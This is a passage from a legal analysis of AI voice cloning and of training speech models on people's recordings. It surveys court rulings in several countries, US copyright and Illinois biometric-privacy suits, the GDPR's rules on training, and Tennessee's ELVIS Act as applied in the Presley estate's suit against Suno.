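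The musicians also make a strong argument that a label can license a recording without having any right to license the performer's identity. Suno has agreements with Warner Music Group and other companies that own recordings. Ford had permission to use the song Midler had made famous, but that did not give it the right to imitate her voice. Suno faces similar claims in California, where the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights have sued over the use of the artists' voices, images and likenesses, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

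### Japan: a ruling for voices in a case the actor lost

Kenjiro Tsuda is a Japanese voice actor with a deep baritone, known for playing Kento Nanami in the animated series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. An anonymous TikTok account called "Nanami", which had more than 200,000 subscribers, posted more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal, narrated by what Tsuda said was an AI copy of his voice. Tsuda sued TikTok to have the videos removed.

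Shortly before the verdict, The Straits Times' *Japanese anime actor fights TikTok over AI voice cloning* (2026) reported that TikTok had argued that the narrator had a "generic male voice" and that any resemblance was subjective. TikTok also questioned whether Tsuda was nationally famous and said that it only provided a place for users to post.

Japan has no statute that gives people a right in their voice. Its Supreme Court recognised publicity rights for names and portraits in 2012, and on 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court extended them to voices for the first time. Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait" (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*). Using a voice without permission and with an obvious intention to exploit its commercial appeal could infringe publicity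 rights.

Tsuda nonetheless lost his claim for removal, because the account had already closed. Reports differ on whether the court also found that this use of Tsuda's voice infringed his rights. Yamaguchi's report for the Associated Press suggests that it did, while The Tokyo Ticker, relying on a report in the music trade press, says the court left the question open. Either way, the court's statement about voices was not the reason for its decision, and other Japanese courts need not follow it.

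The government is moving in the same direction. In August 2026 the justice ministry published non-binding guidelines that describe the voice as subject to publicity rights. The Tokyo Ticker reports that the economy ministry is considering adding the word "voice" to Japan's unfair competition law. When the actors' union explained a draft of the justice ministry's guidelines to its members, it warned that a character's name can be enough to identify the actor who voices it, and that labelling a clone "AI" or "unofficial" does not make it lawful.

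### China, Germany and India

In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a synthetic voice made from a professional voice artist's audiobook recordings. The artist had made the recordings for a media company, which passed them to a software firm. The firm used them to create the synthetic voice, which reached the public through a text-to-speech app. China's Civil Code protects a person's voice by applying its rules on portraits. The court held that this protection extends to a synthetic voice if listeners can connect it with the person by its timbre, intonation and way of speaking.

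The media company argued that it owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this did not include permission to turn the artist's voice into an AI product. It ordered the media company and the software firm to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, but did not make the businesses further down the chain pay damages, because they had not been at fault. The decision clearly separates a performer's consent to be recorded from consent to have their voice replicated. It also means that an app operator who buys a voice in good faith may owe no damages.

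In August 2025 a Berlin regional court ruled for Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis into German. A YouTuber had used a synthetic voice resembling Lehmann's in two videos that also promoted his online shop. German law protects the voice as part of a general right of personality, which covers private individuals as well as celebrities. The court compared the software to a human impersonator and asked whether a substantial part of the audience would take the voice for Lehmann's. It awarded him €4,000, the fee it thought he could have charged for a licence. That is a fair price for two videos but a weak deterrent, since the YouTuber paid roughly what permission would have cost.

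Indian judges have gone furthest against the makers of cloning tools, though mostly through temporary orders. India has no statute on personality rights. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred a group of defendants, including some not yet identified, from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh, holding that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's rights. On that reasoning, a developer could not defend itself by saying that the user chose the celebrity. But judges often issue these orders before hearing from the defendants, so the orders are a fast remedy but weaker evidence of what Indian law finally requires.

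### Denmark's proposal

Courts in these countries extended existing rights to cover clones, but Denmark's government proposed a new right in 2025. This addition to the Copyright Act would let people object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. Everyone would have this right, without having to show fame or a commercial motive, and it would last until 50 years after their death. Satire and parody would remain lawful. The government planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026, but the final text may differ from the proposal.

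This design would help a woman whose neighbour posts a clone of her voice online to humiliate her, whereas the American right of publicity largely would not. It covers only publication, so it would not stop him from making and keeping the clone, or from playing it to her family over the phone. It also would not affect anyone who trains a model on her recordings.

### When a voice merely sounds like someone

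None of these systems requires a claimant to prove that the copy came from their own recordings. California's statute is a partial exception, because the *Midler* court read it as covering only a person's actual voice. The other tests depend mainly on whether people recognise the person, which greatly helps someone fighting a clone because the developer usually has the evidence of how it was made.

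However, a rule based only on whether listeners recognize a voice would be unfair to people who naturally sound like the claimant. If Google's actor has always sounded like Greene, he has the same right as Greene to earn money from his own voice, but such a rule would prevent him from selling it because Greene became famous first. American judge-made law avoids this by requiring deliberate imitation, and the Tokyo court by requiring an obvious intention to exploit the voice's appeal. The German and Chinese decisions gave more weight to what listeners hear, but both concerned voices made with software, and neither court had to decide what happens when a real person naturally sounds like the claimant.

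Intention is hard to prove, but there is often some evidence of it. In 2024 OpenAI suspended one of ChatGPT's voices after the actress Scarlett Johansson said that it sounded "eerily similar" to hers. She had earlier declined to work with the company on the project, and the court in *Midler* was persuaded by the same pattern of a refusal followed by a sound-alike. Greene never had such a conversation with Google, so his lawyers will need other evidence. Vondran says the likely sources are the instructions Google gave its actor, any mention of Greene or NPR by its developers, the questions it asked test listeners, and whether it changed the voice after Greene objected.

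## Does the law require consent to train on a person's recordings?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule that developers must ask people before training a model on recordings of them. In the United States, the right of publicity gives people some control over copies of their voice, but it mostly does not cover training when nobody outside the company hears the results. Americans who object to training have therefore turned to copyright, contracts and an Illinois law on biometric data. In the EU, data protection law covers training directly, but consent is only one of several legal grounds a developer can rely on.

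### Copyright belongs to the owner of the recording

In the US, the copyright owner of a sound recording has the exclusive right to copy it and to make new versions from its actual sounds. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act limits the right to those sounds, so anyone may make a new recording that imitates the old one, however closely. Copyright therefore does not protect the voice in the recording.

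Training normally involves copying, because a developer has to store the recordings before training a model on them. The copyright owner may therefore have a claim, but the owner often isn't the speaker. A film studio usually owns the recordings of its actors, a publisher may own a narrator's reading, and a podcast guest rarely owns any part of the episode. These owners can license the recordings to an AI company without asking the speaker. The volunteers who read for LibriVox, the free audiobook site behind the LibriHeavy collection, put their recordings in the public domain, so they have no copyright to enforce.

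People who do own their recordings may have given permission through a website's terms. Musicians are suing Google over Lyria, its song generator. They claim, among other things, that Google broke through technical locks to get their music. Google (2026) answered in June that it had no need to, because the musicians had uploaded the music to YouTube themselves.

### What US judges have decided about fair use

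A developer that copied recordings without a licence can win by showing that the copying was fair use. Under this defence, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the work. Three federal trial judges applied the test to AI training in 2025 and reached different results.

- In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing legal search tool. Ross appealed.
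- In June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of language models on books was fair use. He did not excuse the pirated copies that the company had downloaded and kept, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.
- Two days after Alsup, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in another case about books, because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training on protected work without permission would be illegal in most cases.

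None of these rulings binds other trial judges, and none concerned speech. Chhabria's reasoning helps narrators most, because he worried that models could flood a market with cheap competing works, and a synthetic narrator competes for the same jobs as a human one. However, the test concerns the market for the copyrighted recording. A narrator could lose all her future work while her old audiobooks sell as well as before, and it is unclear whether a judge would count that loss.

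Music cases may settle part of this question. In November 2025, Suno described fair use in training as the "core question" of a copyright suit against it in Massachusetts (Suno, 2025).

In the EU, a 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the rights owner has reserved that use. This rule therefore also leaves the decision mainly to rights owners.

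### Lehrman v. Lovo: what the actors agreed to

The most detailed American ruling on voices and training arose from two jobs on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" asked Linnea Sage, a New York voice actor, to record some scripts. When she asked what they were for, he said they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. He paid her $400.

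In May 2020 an anonymous user hired another actor, Paul Lehrman, to make recordings for "research purposes". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the buyer would not use them for anything else, and the buyer gave it. He delivered 104 recordings and received $1,200.

Both buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sold synthetic voice-overs by subscription. According to the actors, "tomlsg" was its co-founder, Tom Lee. In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo confirmed that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings but said it had permission. The actors sued in New York in May 2024.

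Lovo asked Judge J. Paul Oetken to dismiss the whole case, so he had to treat the actors' account as true. Oetken (2025) ruled on the claims one by one in *Opinion and Order*, dated 10 July.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages could form a contract that limited use of the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law, commercial use of a voice without written consent | Survived | "Voice" can include a digital clone |
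| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights that it did not have |
| Copyright: Sage's own recording in promotions | Survived | Lovo played part of it to investors and on YouTube |
| Copyright: training the model | Failed, with permission to amend | The actors had not explained what training involves |
| Copyright: speech from the clones | Failed | An imitation does not copy the original sounds |
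| Copyright: helping customers to infringe | Failed | No customer had reproduced the original recordings |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Failed | The voices were what the actors sold, not a sign of who had made it |
| Federal trademark law: false advertising | Failed | A false claim to hold a licence is not about the nature of the product |
| Fraud | Failed | It repeated the contract claim, and the actors had not shown the kind of loss that counts |
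| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Failed | New York's Civil Rights Law displaces them |

The contract ruling matters most for training consent. Fiverr's standard terms let someone who buys a voice-over use it forever and for any purpose except advertising and broadcast commercials, which cost extra. Lovo argued that this allowed it to train its model. Oetken held that Lovo's messages to the actors could override the terms, because creating a commercial AI model is neither academic research nor a test script for a radio advertisement. Without those messages, Lovo's argument would have been much stronger, and an actor who delivered the same recordings without asking questions might have licensed training without knowing it.

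Lovo also argued that the messages could not be a binding written contract because its staff had used screen names. Oetken disagreed because New York law accepts any symbol as a signature if the sender means to be bound. An ordinary chat can therefore set limits on the use of a recording.

On the New York voice claim, Lovo pointed out that the legislature had extended the law to digital replicas in 2021, but only for dead people. Oetken replied that the state's highest court had already applied the older sections to computer-made images of the living, and saw no reason to treat voices differently. Lovo also relied on the one-year limit for suing, which normally starts when a company first publishes the material. Oetken allowed the claim to continue because a clone keeps producing new recordings, and each may count as a new publication.

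### The argument over spectrograms

The actors filed a new version of the training claim three weeks later. In *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), their law firm, Pollock Cohen, alleged that Lovo had turned the recordings into spectrograms and trained on those. Lovo did this, the firm thought, either by training one network to produce output that a second network couldn't tell from the real thing, or by adjusting the model to make the real audio as probable as possible. The lawyers argued that both methods duplicate the recordings hundreds of thousands of times or more. They also said that Lovo had built a separate neural network for each actor's voice.

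In its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo argued that copyright in a recording covers only its actual sounds, and that a spectrogram is a chart that contains none. The actors compared making a spectrogram from a recording to turning a CD into MP3 files, which courts treat as copying. Lovo replied that an MP3, unlike a spectrogram, still plays the sounds.

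Neither comparison is exact. A spectrogram can't be played directly, but software can turn it back into speech very close to the original, and many speech models produce their audio this way. Lovo had better reason to doubt the number of copies, since a program can compute a spectrogram once and then read it many times. But its argument leaves out the audio files, which do contain the actual sounds and which a developer usually copies onto its computers before computing any spectrogram.

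Oetken never ruled on the point. According to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), the company filed on 27 May under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, under which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. The filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, and Oetken stayed the case the next day, less than three weeks before a hearing on the training claim.

Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities presumably exclude anything Lovo might owe the actors suing it. Those actors wanted to represent every actor whose voice Lovo had used without permission, and even if they win, there may be little money to share.

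### Illinois requires a written release for a voiceprint

Among American laws, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 comes closest to requiring consent for training. It covers fingerprints, eye scans, scans of hand or face geometry, and voiceprints. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which can be signed electronically. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell or otherwise profit from the data.

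People can sue under the Act without proving that the violation harmed them. They can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, or their actual losses if these are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation, but the legislature changed the law in 2024 so that a person can generally recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. Because a training set can include so many people, a company could still owe between $1 billion and $5 billion if a million Illinois residents had valid claims.

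Companies have already paid large settlements under such laws. Loevy + Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), from a Chicago law firm now suing Meta, lists settlements of $68.5 million over Instagram in Illinois and $1.4 billion with Texas, whose biometric law also covers voiceprints. An Illinois court has also certified a class of users of Apple's voice assistant Siri. According to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026), the class will probably number in the millions.

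The Act does not define "voiceprint". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *The voiceprint you didn't mean to create*, distinguishes it from a plain recording, explaining that a voiceprint comes from analysing features such as pitch and cadence to identify a speaker or tell speakers apart. Photographs are also outside the Act, although courts have applied it to face measurements taken from photographs.

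Courts have looked more closely at the meaning of "voiceprint" in *Delgado v. Meta*. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, says Meta took her voiceprint when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. According to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, she cited a privacy policy stating that voice recordings "may be used to identify you" and a 2020 Meta patent on identifying users by voice. Meta replied that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her.

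In 2024, according to Courthouse News, Judge Susan Illston held that Delgado had to allege only that the data made Meta capable of identifying her, not that Meta had done so. A 2025 order from the Northern District of California discussed an earlier case that Meta had won in the federal appeals court. The appeals judges accepted that the Act applies to a company that could identify people from their data, whether or not it does, but found that Meta's "face signatures" could not identify anyone.

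In a May 2026 ruling that became public in June, Illston refused to decide Delgado's case without a trial. The open question is whether Meta's voice-processing systems and account data together could identify users by their voices, according to *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (Dinzeo, 2026).

Other states accept looser forms of permission. In September 2026, a judge dismissed a California voiceprint suit against Meta after finding that the user had authorised the company to use his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*).

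### The 2026 suits over training

In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Adobe, Samsung and the synthetic speech company ElevenLabs under the Act. The claimants include the broadcast journalists Carol Marin and Philip Rogers and the narrators Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif. According to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*, they allege that the companies built voice products with voiceprints taken from the internet and elsewhere, without written consent, notice or a published retention policy.

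Musicians had already sued Suno, Udio and Google under the same law. By late May, *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), a list on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, included at least twelve cases under that law.

Loevy + Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) relies on the fact that Google already asks some people for consent. When Google makes a synthetic voice from an actor's recordings, the actor reads out a statement agreeing to the creation of a voice model. The complaint contrasts this with the hundreds of thousands of hours of speech used for the first stage of training, for which Google built no such system. This is good evidence that Google knew how to ask for consent, but weaker evidence that it believed it had to ask before training. The actor's statement covers a model that speaks in that actor's voice, which calls for replication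 consent, and a company could reasonably ask for that while disputing that it needs consent for training.

In late July, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the voice actors' suits against them. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), a report in an e-commerce newsletter, both companies argued that the claimants had offered no facts to show that any of their recordings were in the training data. Google added that it trains on licensed YouTube content and that nobody had given any reason to think it extracts voiceprints.

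The first argument is hard for the claimants to answer because they cannot see the training data. A narrator might know that a company trained on "audiobooks" without being able to show that it used hers. Oetken faced a similar problem in Lovo's case. He let the actors rely on what they reasonably believed and on public information about how AI models work, but he required more detail than they had first given.

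Companies have also argued that the suits have too little connection to Illinois. Illinois laws generally apply only to events that took place mainly in Illinois, and a developer may have collected and processed the recordings in another state. *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons* (Biometric Update) describes how Google used this defence in 2024 against two people whose faces were in a training dataset made from public photographs. In April 2026, Udio made the related argument that running a website that people in Illinois can visit does not give an Illinois court power over how it developed its technology (Moreno 2026, *Udio Urges Illinois Court To Ax AI Music Copyright Suit*). These arguments may threaten the training suits more than Delgado's, since she used the audio features herself as an Illinois resident.

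In the Lyria case, Google also argued that the musicians had merely repackaged their copyright complaint about training as privacy and publicity claims. Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that biometric claims could let creators avoid the fair use defence, according to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*. But a biometric claim differs from a copyright claim because it belongs to the speaker, whoever owns the recording, and concerns measuring the speaker's voice, which a company could do even with a recording it had licensed.

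### Does a speech model contain voiceprints?

The answer may differ for each stage of making a model.

Developers often use speaker-recognition software to prepare training data. HeyGen's developers, for example, use it to match speakers across videos. The software produces speaker embeddings, which are very likely to count as voiceprints because they can be used to tell people apart. A developer can argue that an embedding without a name identifies nobody. That argument works for an unknown caller, but a podcast's title usually includes its host's name, much as Meta's account data could supply a name for Delgado's voice.

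Spectrograms are harder to classify. The word "voiceprint" became popular in the 1960s through Lawrence Kersta, an engineer who claimed that people could identify speakers by comparing spectrograms by eye. Lovo's defence in the copyright case, that a spectrogram is a chart of a voice's features, comes close to that older meaning. A developer that wins on copyright this way could weaken its position in Illinois. But suitable software can identify a speaker from almost any clear recording. If that were enough, almost every clear recording would be a voiceprint, and the distinction that Barnes & Thornburg draw would disappear. Courts will probably require some processing aimed at telling speakers apart.

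A finished general model is the weakest place to look for voiceprints. Kim and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that Voicebox does not store individual readers' voices in any distinct way. But a model fine-tuned to sound like one person has extra parameters that exist to reproduce that voice. If the actors were right that Lovo built a separate network for each of them, those networks are much closer to voiceprints than a general model is.

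The Act's duty to get a release applies when a company collects or obtains voiceprints, so a developer can be liable even if its finished model contains none. If it computed embeddings for an Illinois narrator without her consent and deleted them a day later, she would still have a claim. The code and records from data preparation are therefore the evidence most likely to decide these cases, but claimants can usually obtain them only if a judge lets the case proceed.

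### Legal grounds for training in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. This includes a recording of a named podcaster, and a recording of an unnamed caller if there is a reasonably likely way to find out who the caller is. The GDPR still applies when a recording has been published online.

Anyone who processes such data needs one of six legal grounds. Three of them matter most for training:

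- **Consent.** The person must agree freely, to a specific purpose, after being told what it involves.
- **A contract with the person.** This can cover an actor whom a developer hires to record speech for a model. It does not help with recordings of people who never dealt with the developer.
- **Legitimate interests.** A developer may go ahead without asking if it has a lawful interest that requires the data and the person's own interests do not outweigh it.

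Developers who collect speech from the web rarely know whom to ask for consent, so they usually rely on legitimate interests. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how this legal ground applies to AI models. The developer must first name a real and lawful interest, then show that it could not reach the same goal in a less intrusive way, such as by using fewer recordings, and finally weigh its interest against the effects on the people concerned.

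The last step depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. A professional narrator who posts demo recordings has a weaker objection than a woman whose cousin uploaded a video of a family argument. Developers can improve their position by leaving out certain sites, respecting signals against automated collection, and announcing their plans early enough for people to object before training starts.

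In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne, Germany, accepted this ground when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had told its users in advance and given them a way to object. The ruling was an urgent one, so it does not finally settle the question. It is also less helpful to a developer that scrapes strangers' audio and has no way to tell them.

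### When a voice or face gets special protection

The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person unless an exception applies. The main exception is explicit consent. Legitimate interests alone are not enough, so it matters a great deal whether a training set counts as biometric data.

The rule does not automatically cover ordinary photographs and recordings. It applies once someone uses technical means to identify a person from them. For example, Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-search tool from billions of online photographs, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

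The European test depends on why a speech developer measures a voice, while Illston's test in *Delgado* depends on what the measurement could be used to do. The same embeddings could therefore be voiceprints in Illinois but fall outside the strict European rule. A developer that uses them only to remove duplicate clips can argue that it is not trying to identify anybody. That argument is weaker if it uses them to find every recording of one person across thousands of videos, even without learning the person's name, because picking someone out from everyone else is very close to unique identification.

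Another exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but it is of limited help to developers. In its guidelines on police use of face recognition, the Board takes the view that publishing a photograph does not make public the biometric measurements that software could extract from it. By the same reasoning, publishing a podcast would not make the speaker's voiceprint public.

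### Withdrawing consent after training

People can withdraw consent at any time, and doing so must be as easy as giving it. The developer must then stop using the data, and must erase it if the person asks and there is no other legal ground for keeping it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interests instead of consent, the person can object, and the developer must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

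Honoring a withdrawal of consent is straightforward for a recording stored in a folder. Suppose an actor agreed to training in January and withdrew in June, after the developer had finished the model. The developer must leave her recordings out of the next training run. Whether it must also do something about the finished model depends on whether the model still contains her personal data.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous. A developer can treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about a person from it and the chance of getting such data by using it are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider every method that somebody is reasonably likely to try to get that data, and should look at how well the model resists known attacks. The developer needs documents to support its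 claim that the model is anonymous.

The Board's example of a model that is not anonymous is one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic that person. The actor in the example could therefore demand the erasure of a "professional clone" of her. Her position is much weaker against a general model like Voicebox, because a copy made from a user's clip of her speech is poor evidence that the model contains her data. The evidence would be stronger if the model produced her voice from her name alone or repeated passages of her recordings.

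The Board also considered models trained unlawfully. If personal data remains in the model, a company that adopts it should check how the developer obtained the data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, and the earlier breach does not make that use unlawful. This gives a developer a reason to make its model anonymous, but it does little for people whose recordings the developer used without a legal ground, though they can still complain about the training. The opinion does not analyse the special rules on biometric data, which leaves a significant gap for voices and faces.

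### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. It would state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, unless another law requires consent. People would get an unconditional right to object to this use of their data. Developers would also have some protection if specially protected data remained in a training set despite proper efforts to keep it out. To qualify, they would have to remove any such data they found or, if removal would take disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's output.

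Another part of the proposal would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This could be the most important change for speech developers, because a company holding a million short clips without names might argue that the GDPR does not apply to the clips, even though it could recognise the same voices in new recordings. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the narrower definition. The proposal will not become law unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

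## What do the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill prohibit?

Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the federal NO FAKES bill specifically address AI copies of people. The ELVIS Act has been in force since 1 July 2024. A Senate committee approved the NO FAKES bill in June 2026, but Congress has not passed it. Both are mainly about replication consent, and both make some suppliers of cloning tools liable. Neither requires consent for training, although one clause of the Tennessee law may affect people who publish datasets.

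### Tennessee's three grounds for suing

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) amended a 1984 law against using people's names, photographs and likenesses in advertising without permission. It added voices, and it gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in all four. There are now three grounds for a civil claim:

- **Commercial use.** Someone knowingly uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness without prior consent to advertise or sell something, or to raise funds.
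- **Making available.** Someone publishes, performs, distributes or otherwise makes available to the public a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise the use.
- **Supplying a tool.** Someone makes available software or other technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness", knowing that the individual did not authorise it.

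The Act defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the real voice or a simulation. A claimant therefore does not have to be a widely known professional singer, as Bette Midler was. But the Act does not specify which listeners must be able to identify the voice. A little-known audiobook reader might be identifiable only to her family and regular audience.

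The definition also covers human imitators, as the law firm Latham & Watkins warned in *The ELVIS Act* (2024). In November 2025 Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the Act over an advertisement. According to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025), the estate says an advertising agency hired a tribute singer to sound as much like Cash as possible.

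Latham & Watkins notes that the two new grounds for liability, making available and supplying a tool, do not explicitly require commercial use. This is clearer for voices than for faces, because the amended law, set out in full in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), still defines a likeness as the use of someone's image "for commercial purposes". Read literally, the law makes a man liable for posting a fake recording of his neighbour's voice even if he earns nothing from it, but it makes him liable for posting a silent fake video of her only if he had a commercial purpose. The legislators probably did not intend this difference.

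### Who can sue, and for what

The person can sue, and so can their heirs after the person dies. A record company with an exclusive contract can also sue on its artist's behalf. The right lasts for ten years after death and then continues until the heirs go two years without using it commercially. Keeping a recording on sale counts as commercial use, so a singer's heirs could hold the right indefinitely.

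A successful claimant can recover their losses and the defendant's profits. If the victim is a member of the armed forces, they can recover three times that amount plus legal fees. The Act has no minimum award like California's $750, so it is much less useful to a private person who cannot show a financial loss. A judge can order the defendant to stop and can have the unauthorised copies destroyed, along with the articles used to reproduce them. Unauthorised use is also a Class A misdemeanour, Tennessee's most serious class of minor crime.

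The exceptions cover news, public affairs and sports; comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; and fleeting uses. A film may also portray a real person as themselves, unless it is intended to pass as an authentic recording of them and succeeds. All of these exceptions apply only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. Before 2024, news and sports coverage was exempt outright. Broadcasters now have to show that the First Amendment protects their use, which would be a defence even without the exception.

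### Which cloning tools does the Act cover?

Early readings of the tool ground differ partly because they rely on different wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) quotes a version that refers to producing "an individual's" voice, apparently from an earlier draft, and concludes that the ground targets any AI platform that lets users create audio. The enacted text is much narrower, requiring "a particular, identifiable individual's" voice. The law firm WSGR notes that it is not yet clear how courts will interpret "primary purpose or function".

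The main function of a general speech model like Voicebox is to turn text into speech, and it was not built around one person. It is therefore probably outside the tool ground, however well it clones voices.

The better view is that a cloning service open to any voice, taken as a whole, falls outside the ground. A claimant could argue that everything the service produces is the voice of some particular person, but then the words "particular, identifiable" would add very little. The supplier must also know that the individual has not given permission, and an open service usually does not know whose voice its next customer will copy. The service would be in a weaker position if it offered a ready-made voice of a named singer, because a court could treat that voice as a tool in its own right.

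The clearest case is a model fine-tuned on one singer. The extra parameters exist to produce her voice, so anyone who shares them knowing that she did not agree is liable. A website that hosts the file may also become liable once she tells it that she never gave permission. The same argument could apply to sharing a speaker embedding of her voice, since ZONOS3-Mini can clone a voice from one. The embedding is data rather than software, but the Act also covers any "other technology".

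The new rules apply only when somebody makes a voice or a tool available. A fan who fine-tunes a model on the singer at home and doesn't share the model or the songs breaks neither rule.

### Does the Act cover training?

Training alone does not fit any of the three grounds. A developer that trains a model on a narrator's audiobooks is not directing her voice at customers to sell them something, and training does not publish anything. The ground covering tools depends on what the finished product is for, not on which recordings were used to train it.

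The narrator's best argument would come from the Act's opening words, which give her a property right in the use of her voice "in any medium in any manner". Training is a use in the ordinary sense. But the Act then lists what someone can be sued for, and a court would probably treat that list as complete.

The making-available ground may apply to publishing a dataset, because it covers real recordings as well as copies, and Davis Wright Tremaine observe that nothing limits it to AI. Suppose a compiler collects phone-in shows, labels the callers by name and puts the audio online for developers to train on. If the compiler knows that the callers did not agree, the callers may have a claim. Someone who trains privately on the same recordings would not be liable under this ground.

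### Elvis Presley's estate and Suno

On 6 November 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises and a group of other rights holders sued the AI music company Suno in federal court in California. So (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* that the suit includes claims under the ELVIS Act and Tennessee's judge-made right of publicity, as well as federal claims for copyright infringement, bypassing copy protection, and removing or changing copyright information. Eminem's publishers sued Suno on the same day, but only the Presley suit includes a claim over a voice.

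The Presley plaintiffs submitted nearly 50 recordings. They say these contain a voice "readily identifiable" as Presley's, a phrase from the Act's definition. They want damages, an order to stop, a full record of the training data and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. The copyright claims cover 859 works. *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, a ChatGPT analysis published by Hetzscholdt (2026), describes these as compositions, so the copyright claims concern the songs, not Presley's recordings of them.

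According to the same analysis, the plaintiffs rely on all three grounds of the ELVIS Act. The claim that Suno makes Presley's voice available to the public looks strongest. Presley died in 1977, but his records are still on sale, so his heirs should still hold the right, and the Act covers simulated voices. Suno can argue that it did not know a particular song would sound like him, or that sending a song to one user does not make it available to the public. The claim that Suno is a prohibited tool looks weak, because Suno generates songs of every kind and imitating Presley is at most a very small part of what it does.

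Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that Suno again said it does not allow artists' names as prompts and that outside companies screen the audio files users upload. If the voice came from a clip of Presley that a user had uploaded, that would weaken the plaintiffs' account of the training but not their claim under the ELVIS Act, which does not depend on how the copy was made.

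Vermeer (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, considers this suit "narrower and more concrete" than Jason Isbell's, because a judge can listen to the songs. The comparison is fair, but Suno also has legal defences that do not depend on how the songs sound. The court may have to decide how far a Tennessee statute applies to songs generated elsewhere, and whether copyright law displaces the claim. On the copyright question, the plaintiffs can cite Judge Breyer's ruling for David Greene, which came from the same federal court.

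### What the federal bill would add

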